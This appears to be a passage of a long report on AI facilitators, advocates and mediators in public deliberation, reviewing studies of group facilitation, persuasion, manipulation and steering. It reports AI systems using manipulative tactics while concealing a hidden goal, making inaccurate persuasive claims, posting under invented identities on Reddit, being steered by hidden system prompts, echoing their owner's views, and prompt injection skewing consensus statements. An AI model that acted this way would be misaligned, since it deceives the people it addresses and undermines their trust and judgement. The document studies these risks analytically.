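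Liu and colleagues also had groups discuss contested political proposals with a facilitator instructed to remain neutral. Participants moved towards the proposals by an average of 0.15 on a five-point scale, both with the learned rules and with the earlier instructions. A shift this small may not matter much. It also cannot be attributed to the facilitator, because there were no unfacilitated groups to show whether people would have moved just as far without one.

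The goal a designer gives a facilitator can also affect the views a group ends up with. People who mostly agree often become more extreme when they talk, because they hear more arguments for the side they already favour. *Consensus or Diversity?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a facilitator that looked for common ground with one that introduced missing perspectives from a Dutch survey on climate policy. With the first, two of four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, while with the second, most became more moderate. Only 16 students took part, so the result is more a reason to run a larger experiment than evidence of a general effect. It does suggest a problem for organisers who treat agreement as a sign of success, since a facilitator can produce agreement by reinforcing a majority.

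### Removing and rewording comments

The LLM facilitators in these experiments could add messages but not delete any. Software on many platforms, however, can hide comments or flag them for a human moderator. Removal gives stronger control than repetition or questioning, because other participants cannot respond to a comment they never saw.

An abuse filter may treat groups of speakers differently even if it applies the same rule to everyone. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of offensive tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the writers identified themselves as African American. These classifiers were older and simpler than current LLMs, so the figure may not apply to tools in use today. A council would have to test its own filter on comments from the people it serves. Having a person make the final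 decision is only a partial check, because moderators' willingness to accept a recommendation depends partly on whether they believe it came from an AI.

Participants in a government's forum have particular reason to suspect censorship. After studying two forums run by the British government, Scott Wright argued in 2006 that the rules for removing comments should be detailed and public, and that an independent party should enforce them. His recommendations would also suit an AI moderator, especially if participants could see that a comment had been removed and appeal the decision.

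The evidence on rewording is more encouraging, at least when participants keep control of their words. In an experiment published in 2023, which Vuk and colleagues cite as a precedent, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired people with opposing views on gun control to chat online. An LLM suggested more courteous or understanding versions of some participants' messages, which they could send, edit or ignore. The suggestions improved people's ratings of the conversation and their respect for each other's right to a view, without systematically changing their opinions on gun control.

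That result does not support software that rewrites comments after people submit them. Mrs Okafor can check that a milder version of her message still makes her point before she chooses it. But if the platform changes the message without asking her, her neighbours respond to something she did not write, and she may not find out why they misunderstood her.

### Improvement or steering

The LLM in the hiring experiment steered groups towards the best candidate. This is easy to call an improvement because the researchers knew which candidate was best. The LLM did not know this, so it could not have been promoting that candidate, and the deciding facts came from the group members.

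The charity study is harder to judge, because there is no correct way to divide money between women's rights and ocean conservation.

In such cases, it helps to ask how the facilitator changed people's minds. If its questions led participants to notice that they did not know what a charity would do with the money, they had a reason to give less and could have looked for an answer. If they gave less because the facilitator had repeated someone's low figure, the repetition bypassed their judgement. The same 5.5-point drop could be an improvement in the first case and manipulation in the second, at least on accounts of manipulation that do not require intent. Parisi and colleagues' data do not show which happened.

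Looking at individual messages is not enough, however, because each can seem reasonable even when the moderator is taking a side. Asking Mrs Okafor to explain her idea is good moderation, but asking only supporters of the repair to explain themselves is partisan. Vuk and colleagues' bot sends messages much like those a partisan moderator might send, such as "Have you considered reliability?" followed by an argument for using AI in healthcare. The bot is more even-handed because it chooses at random among the missing arguments. That protection depends on the list of arguments, and whoever leaves one off has the same power as the chair who left the repair off her list.

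Organisers can publish the list and the rules, and Liu and colleagues' system makes this easier by recording which rules it cites for each decision to speak or stay silent. But the instructions in the charity study also looked fair as written. Researchers have to compare many similar groups with and without the facilitator to find out whether such rules favour one outcome, and no council can do that from a single meeting.

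Until someone has done that for a given system, an organiser could limit the facilitator to inviting quiet members to speak and asking what information is missing, and leave the members to propose the figures and decide when they agree. This would avoid the ready-made splits and early announcements of consensus seen in the transcripts. Some risk would remain, because the largest shift in donations coincided with the questioning facilitator, which mostly asked questions.

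## Deceptive speech and persuasion by AI systems that argue

Most of the facilitators in those experiments were told to stay neutral. An AI advocate takes a side and influences people mainly through what it tells them. The chair in the block of flats influenced her neighbours in the same way when she claimed to have compared three quotations. None of them had asked a lift company for a price, so they took her word for it.

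Deliberation depends on this sort of trust because nobody can check everything. One resident knows something about motors, another has rung the insurer, and Mrs Okafor knows how often the lift strands her. They can pool this knowledge only if they generally believe each other. If everyone assumes the others say whatever helps their own side, the reports are worthless and people may as well vote without talking.

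### What a biased speaker can credibly say

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who wants a different outcome. They studied "cheap talk", statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose an engineer has inspected the lift and only he knows how much the necessary work will cost. The cost is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £40,000. The residents want to spend exactly what the lift needs, and they mind a large error much more than a small one. The engineer will do the work, so he would like them to spend £4,000 more than that. If they believed any figure he gave, he would add £4,000. They would expect this and subtract £4,000, so he would add £8,000, and before long they would learn nothing from his figures.

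A vaguer report can still be honest. Suppose the engineer says only "small job" or "big job", and everyone takes "small" to mean less than £12,000. Residents who hear "small job" spend £6,000, the middle of that range, and residents who hear "big job" spend £26,000. If the lift needs £8,000, he would like them to spend £12,000, which is closer to £6,000 than to £26,000, so he truthfully says "small job". If it needs £15,000, he would like them to spend £19,000, which is closer to £26,000, so he truthfully says "big job".

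The dividing line has to be in the right place. If "small" meant less than £20,000, the two messages would lead to spending of £10,000 and £30,000. An engineer who knew the lift needed £18,000 would then say "big job", because £30,000 is closer to the £22,000 he wants.

This engineer can credibly use at most two messages. If he wanted the residents to overspend by only £1,000, he could use four. If he wanted them to overspend by £10,000, they would have no reason to listen to him. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result that the further apart the interests of speaker and listener are, the less the speaker can credibly say.

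Nobody in this example is deceived, because the residents know what the engineer wants, though they learn less than he could have told them. To deceive them, he would have to hide his interest, perhaps by posing as an independent inspector.

### Why politicians do not lie all the time

The engineer speaks once and never sees the residents again. Riker also saw little room for honest talk in politics, because he expected politicians to misrepresent what they wanted whenever it helped them win. In "All Men Are Liars" (1998), Mackie replied that politicians deal with the same colleagues and voters for years. A legislator caught lying about one bill will find it harder to gather votes for the next, and rivals have strong reason to expose the lie. On this view, concern for their reputation keeps politicians honest most of the time, even if they don't much value honesty.

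This argument depends on listeners being able to connect a speaker with their earlier statements. It therefore applies reasonably well to a chair who will meet her neighbours in the stairwell, but much less well to an online account that someone opened last week and can abandon tomorrow.

### Lies, misleading truths and indifference

The chair lied when she cited imaginary quotations, because she knew the claim was false and wanted her neighbours to believe it. She could also have misled them with a true statement. If the lift broke down 31 times last year and one cheap door sensor caused 28 of those failures, giving only the total would be accurate but would suggest that the whole machine is worn out.

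The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a third possibility in his essay "On Bullshit" (1986). A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. If the chair says the lift fails "every other day" because it sounds impressive, without checking the log, she might even be right, but her neighbours would still be foolish to rely on her.

An LLM can produce a false price without anyone wanting it to. Residents who believe the price are as mistaken as if someone had lied to them, even if a machine that intends nothing cannot lie. Frankfurt's idea of indifference to the truth also fits some of the people who run such systems, such as a deployer who picks the most persuasive settings for an AI advocate and never checks its statements.

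### More claims, more persuasion, less accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes an AI advocate persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chatted with one of 19 LLMs about a political issue from a balanced set of 707. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

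In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message by the same model had a clearly smaller effect than conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models used one of eight randomly assigned strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's own moral values. Telling the models to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which is a little surprising because many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each person.

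Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims in a conversation, but the claims became less reliable. The table shows the percentage of claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate. Professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings largely agreed with the software's.

| Model | Told to use facts and evidence | Told to use another strategy |
|---|---|---|
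| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

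Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded better than accurate ones. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what determined lying could achieve. The more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model gets more claims wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly.

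The same pattern appeared when the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies. With the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for falsehoods. The method also made a small model that can run on an ordinary computer about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a model this persuasive without a leading AI company's cooperation.

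### Voters who knew that the chatbot would argue

Cheap-talk theory suggests that people should discount a speaker whose aim they know. Hause Lin and colleagues' election experiments in 2024 and 2025 bear on this because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 citizens discussed it with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and use facts.

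*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about two or three points on a 100-point scale after three rounds of messages. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports a shift of almost four points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and of up to ten points among opposition supporters in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

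People may have had good reason not to dismiss what they read. They could check many of the claims, unlike the engineer's report, and an argument can be sound whoever makes it. But reputation does seem to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when it tried to correct people's economic misconceptions if they perceived it as politically biased. Knowing that a chatbot has been told to argue may put people off less than believing that it favours the other side.

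The chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that imbalances in the models' knowledge could explain this. Even if rival parties all used the same model and wanted their chatbots to be truthful, their supporters would not be equally well informed.

Vargiu and Nai contrast these effects with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a person can move three points on a scale without changing their vote. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose (2025)* made a more direct comparison. People either talked about a policy with a chatbot based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, and the two had almost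 identical effects on average. Advertisements can also reach people who are unwilling to hold a political conversation.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

A video is a different kind of opponent from a person because it cannot answer questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared LLMs with skilled people in the same text chat. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

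The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how many points further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
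| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used more facts but became only slightly more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The experiment's rules probably exaggerated the difference in speed, since the debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a person could do in a public debate.

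Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. This undermines the hope that people will stop believing a dishonest advocate, at least while they are talking to it alone.

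In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The gap is large, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

The effects on attitudes shrank greatly over time. Five to ten months after the conversations in the first three experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A citizens' assembly vote held straight after such conversations would therefore be subject to the full effect, but little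 of it might remain by an election the following year.

### Manipulative tactics and their success

A persuasive system can be informative, and most of the claims in these experiments were accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied manipulation specifically, measuring a model's tactics separately from their effects. Its nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, who made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements.

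Some participants read a set of cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting an option. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and pressure to follow the crowd. In the other, they gave it the goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

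Another LLM then searched the policy conversations for eight such tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. On policy questions, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and made more people willing to sign a petition. The manipulative version was not significantly more effective than the other there, though it did better on some measures in the studies of investments and health.

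Some tactics may backfire. Participants were less likely to end up agreeing with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when participants were already resisting.

Anyone auditing an AI advocate therefore needs to look at both its tactics and its effects. Auditors who look only at tactics could approve a chatbot that persuades people with a flood of unreliable facts. Failed attempts at manipulation would not show up in an audit of effects alone, but Akbulut and colleagues consider them harmful because they disrespect a person's capacity to reason.

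Both versions of Gemini also concealed their goal from participants. A model told not to deceive people but given a hidden goal can still deceive them about that goal, and the speaker's goal is the most important fact in cheap-talk theory. A comparison with a version that disclosed its goal would show how much the concealment contributed.

### Private conversations and public replies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from conversations between one person and one chatbot. In a deliberating group, somebody else can object. Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can prevail only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A participant alone with an AI advocate mostly gets information about one position.

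Groups should do better in some respects. A resident who has read the lift's maintenance log can tell the others about the door sensor. If one of the AI system's claims turns out to be false, the group may start to doubt the rest. Druckman and Nelson's experiments on framing also suggest a strong opposing case can cancel much of an argument's effect when people discuss both.

An AI advocate's speed makes it harder to rebut. If it posted 37 claims in the residents' group chat, and a person took 95 seconds to answer each one, the answers would take nearly an hour. Several people could share the work, or use another AI system to find the errors. But they would have less time for anything else, and the advocate would have set the agenda even if they refuted most of what it wrote. Limiting the length and number of messages might help, since the slower AI did no better than the coached debaters.

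Private conversations cause a different problem, because an AI advocate could speak to forty residents separately and give each a different account. A chair who tells the elderly residents that a repair would take months, and the thrifty ones that it would cost £20,000, risks discovery when they compare notes at the meeting. Tailored arguments added little persuasion in the 2025 experiments, but the participants never met to discuss what they had read. The experiments also did not test whether false claims are harder to refute when each person has heard a different set.

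So the measured effects could be larger or smaller than those in a real assembly. Discussion might undo some of the effects, or participants might repeat false claims to neighbours who trust them more than they would trust a chatbot. Researchers could test this by having some members of a group talk with an AI advocate beforehand, then comparing everyone's opinions after the group has met.

### False identities on r/ChangeMyView

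One experiment did put AI advocates into a public debate. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments in total, on a forum with over 3.8 million members.

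Some of the AI accounts used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Apart from the false identity, such a comment could have been entirely accurate, so a fact-checker could have missed the deception.

A speaker's identity matters to an argument for two reasons. First, a claim such as "I went through this, and the law did not help me" is evidence only if it is true. Second, people use identity to infer what a speaker probably wants. Readers might expect a Black man to support Black Lives Matter, so his criticism seems more credible because it appears to go against his own interest. Falsely claiming such an identity is like the engineer in the lift example posing as an independent inspector. Many accounts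 with false identities could also together make an opinion look more popular than it is.

Other members could reply to these comments, but the experiment came to light only when the researchers wrote to the moderators, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the importance of the topic justified it. The university stood by its approval of the study, though Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a warning. Mackie's argument has little force in a case like this, because the accounts were disposable and invented personas such as the trauma counsellor had no real reputation for readers to damage.

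PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports a claim that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. This figure deserves caution because it came from the researchers' draft, and ordinary forum members may put much less effort into a reply than a team running an experiment. The case is stronger evidence that AI advocates can pass as people in a long-running debate than of how much the false identities helped them persuade.

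### Delegates for absent citizens

An AI system can also misstate a speaker's identity or views by accident. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate in place of people. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns as a "memory". It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for the user and rank possible consensus statements. The Schulze method determines the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. An agent can also propose its own statement if an important position is missing, so Mrs Okafor's delegate could put the repair on the list.

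That helps her only if the delegate has accurate information about her views. Suppose it has recorded that she lives on a small pension but never asked her about the lift. It might write, under her name, that she would rather wait until the building can afford the work. Her neighbours would then believe something false about her, and she might not know that the discussion had taken place.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were because they could not directly measure how faithfully the agents represented people. Similarity, where 1 means identical in meaning, averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those written after the agent had interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer records of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. These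 results suggest that the agents often gave the model's usual view of a topic instead of the user's, though only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users interviewed may have differed from the others.

Users can correct their agents, and the site emails them each week about an action that may need review. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but some had probably never read what their agents wrote. When a user corrects an agent's memory, the change affects later discussions but leaves earlier opinions as they were. An active agent can therefore repeat the same mistake in dozens of discussions before anyone notices.

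The opinions in this case count as deceptive speech in the broad sense, even though no one is trying to deceive, because they are apt to give readers false beliefs about the people behind them. Labelling them as AI-written would warn readers to be careful, but it would not tell them what Mrs Okafor wanted. A topic interview, followed by her approval before the agent posts anything, would be more useful, but it would take up more of the time that delegates are meant to save.

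### How much of human deception carries over

AI advocates, like human speakers, can deceive people about facts, even if nobody intends it. The effect of this deception is smaller than the headline figures, which measure the influence of true and false claims together. As a rough estimate, if every claim adds the same amount, false claims would account for about 16% of the 9.4-point average shift in the 2025 experiments, or 1.5 points. For the most persuasive combination, they would account for almost five of the 15.9 points.

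AI systems can presumably also mislead people with true statements, but these experiments barely tested this. Fact-checkers rated claims one at a time, so a true remark like "the lift broke down 31 times last year" would have passed even if it was misleading in context. The accuracy figures may therefore understate how often participants formed a false impression.

Lying about who is speaking is the form of human deception that AI systems can reproduce most completely. A person can usually keep only a few invented life stories consistent at once, whereas an LLM can write hundreds. The Reddit experiment shows that such identities can go undetected through months of open discussion, although nobody has measured how much more persuasive they make an argument.

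Of the restraints on human speech, concern for reputation carries over least to AI systems. A chatbot loses nothing when someone catches it in a falsehood, and its operator can rename it. Reputation can still restrain the council, party or company behind the system if people know which one it is.

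## Who can steer an AI mediator: owners, organisers and participants

When an AI-written summary of residents' emails leaves out a repair, residents who object may not know whom to blame. A company trained the model, the chair wrote its instructions and chose which emails it read, and other residents wrote those emails. Any of them could have caused the omission, and the summary would look the same in each case.

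### Defaults that the developer sets

A developer chooses the text a model learns from and the kinds of answer that training rewards. These choices set how the model responds by default. If its defaults lean politically, every organiser who uses the model gets the same lean without asking for it.

Most leading models seem to lean left of centre. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, cites several studies that found this, though they disagree about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Some put Grok with the majority, while another found it the only right-leaning model among eight. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that people overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the instructions made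 users see many models as more neutral. An organiser can therefore correct a model's default slant fairly easily, but can also make it worse.

Developers say they want neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". In a summary reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The biased responses mostly stated personal opinions, covered one side more fully or echoed a user's heated language. OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models.

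Anthropic wants its model Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares six models' responses to pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Fortune (2025) lists these scores for even-handedness: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

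Anthropic used Claude to grade its competitors, so it repeated part of its political bias test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair counts as even-handed depends on the definition. Responding this way would be a serious fault in a mediator, because it could acknowledge a resident's argument politely but leave out its content.

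There is no agreed definition to settle such cases. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that OpenAI calls political bias an open research problem. Governments can also influence what developers treat as neutral. Fortune points to the Trump administration's procurement rules, which make complaints of bias a business risk for AI companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argues that some answers Anthropic rewards as neutral, such as lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", follow current political demands in the United States.

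For a council, the larger problem is that none of these tests resembles its task of summarising public comments. A model may argue equally well for and against gun control and still give one side more space when it summarises four hundred comments. In the study of European Parliament debates, which came closer to this task, Claude's summaries covered left-of-centre parties better than others.

A slanted model is comparable to a partisan chair, and Spada and Vreeland's experiment showed that a human moderator can shift a group's views with a few remarks. But a slanted model used by a hundred councils biases them all in the same direction, while the biases of a hundred different chairs partly cancel out across the country.

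### One changed paragraph and a platform full of replies

A deployer controls a model mostly through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Users normally do not see this prompt. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, told Fortune (2025) that changing it can alter a system's behaviour quickly without a full update.

xAI both develops Grok and deploys it on X, Musk's social media platform, where anyone can tag it in a public thread and get a public reply. Newsday (2025) carries the Associated Press's account of what happened there on 14 May 2025. At 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions. People who asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service's new name then received replies about violence against white farmers in South Africa and the claim of a "white genocide", which the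 South African government strongly denies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject.

Nearly two days after the change, xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated company policy. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Musk had expressed similar views about South Africa, but xAI did not say why the employee made the change. In February, the company had also blamed an employee for instructing Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

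By xAI's own account, a single employee could insert a political claim into conversations across a major platform. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. Golbeck thought that whoever made it had made a mistake, which caused the reply to appear far more often than intended. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the baseball fans would not have seen the reply, and people asking about South Africa would have had little reason to suspect anything.

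Later changes were less conspicuous. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. The New York Times then asked Grok 41 political questions under the instructions that xAI had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*). It found that by 11 July the updates had pushed more than half the answers to the right, particularly those about government or the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

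The test is small, with 41 questions, but the method is sound because it separates the effect of the instructions from that of training. The shift to the left suggests that broad instructions give a deployer only imprecise control. A deployer with a narrower aim can be more precise, like the researchers who had search summaries stress only benefits or only harms.

Publishing the instructions helps outsiders run such tests, as long as the published version is complete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison could not find that line in the published prompt history.

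Some steering may also happen without any instruction. xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject to match the company's position. In the explanation Willison quotes, xAI attributed this to the model's own reasoning about who had made it. The company then added an instruction to prevent it. Someone who had read only the earlier instructions might not have predicted the behaviour.

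### Choosing the question and the documents

An organiser can bias a summary without giving the model any political instructions. For example, the chair of a residents' meeting could ask for a summary of "residents' views on paying for the new lift", which assumes the old one will be replaced, or leave out the only two emails that mention a repair. The model might then summarise its material faithfully, and an auditor who checked the model for slant would miss the bias.

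Councils can do the same with a commissioned report. A council that wants a bypass asks consultants which of two routes is better, and they compare the routes honestly without considering whether the town needs a bypass. Readers can spot this if the report includes its terms of reference. For an AI summary, readers need both the instructions and a list of the documents supplied, because they could not learn about the two missing emails from the published prompt alone.

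Organisers can also redo an AI summary much more quickly than a consultant's draft. A council that dislikes a consultant's draft has to argue with the consultant, who may refuse to change it. With an AI, the organiser can generate ten more summaries and publish the most convenient one. Each of the eleven might be defensible on its own, but the organiser would still have chosen among them.

### A fact-checker with an owner

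Grok's use on X shows how much a public debate can come to depend on an AI system that one company controls. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, and in about 18% of prompts users asked Grok to verify something. Individual replies usually reached few people, and 77% of users called on Grok only once, so any influence comes from the number of replies.

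Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. They also collected a sample of such requests from January and February 2026 and compared Grok's answers with Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write and rate on X. Grok gave about thirty answers for every questioned post that displayed a note.

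Grok's fact-checking is reasonably accurate by professional standards. A revised version of *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found that on 188 posts professionals had rated, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Its accuracy varies by subject. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during that year's conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated images and sometimes judged content correctly, citing professional fact-checkers.

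An agreement rate cannot reveal a political slant, since a checker whose errors all favoured one party could score as well as one whose errors were random. Renault and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people had done in earlier studies. xAI's instructions may have changed Grok's opinions, but they evidently had not made its fact-checks in 2025 defend the right. An overall pattern could still hide an instruction about one subject, such as South Africa.

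In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by LLMs changed beliefs roughly as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Knowing who owns a system seems to make some people discount its answers, as cheap-talk theory would predict, whether or not the answers are accurate.

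Grok's answers often give readers no source to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 30.4% of them named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 9.8% offered no evidence. Community Notes are slower and rarer, but harder for one person to slant, because an owner would have to change the scoring rules or win over many volunteers. Slanting Grok might take one paragraph of instructions. Indicator reports that activity on Community Notes fell after Grok's launch, although Renault and colleagues do not claim that Grok caused the fall. If people are switching to Grok, they are relying on a single company for a check that used to depend on many people.

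### What participants can do

Participants have the least control over a mediator, because each supplies only a small part of its input. But Gudiño-Rosero, Contet and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* that submitted texts can skew the consensus statements LLMs write, and that defences substantially reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. Other participants may also find this harder to notice than a resident trying to take over the minutes at an ordinary meeting.

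A simpler way to gain influence is to pretend to be more people. Many of the safeguards that protect minorities in a consultation rely on counting heads, so fake participants can gain that protection and take it away from real minorities. Under justified representation, the thirty bus passengers among ninety voters were just numerous enough to secure one of the three places. Suppose someone adds forty-five fake accounts that all approve a property developer's comment. There are now 135 apparent participants, so a group needs forty-five members to qualify. The fake group qualifies, and the bus passengers lose their guarantee.

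### Twenty thousand comments on gas appliances

The best-documented recent case is from Southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people. In June 2025 its board considered a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances and received more than 20,000 comments opposing it. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that describes itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and the agency's staff corroborated this. Canary Media reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company.

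Much of this could be legitimate, since campaigns have long helped supporters write to officials, and a letter can express a resident's view even if software drafted it. The serious allegation is that residents' names appeared on comments they knew nothing about. According to an advocates' statement on CleanTechnica (2026), staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, and at least three said they had not written to the agency. The advocates supported the proposal and so had an interest in discrediting the comments. Three denials show that some comments were false, but not how many. California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate in March 2026.

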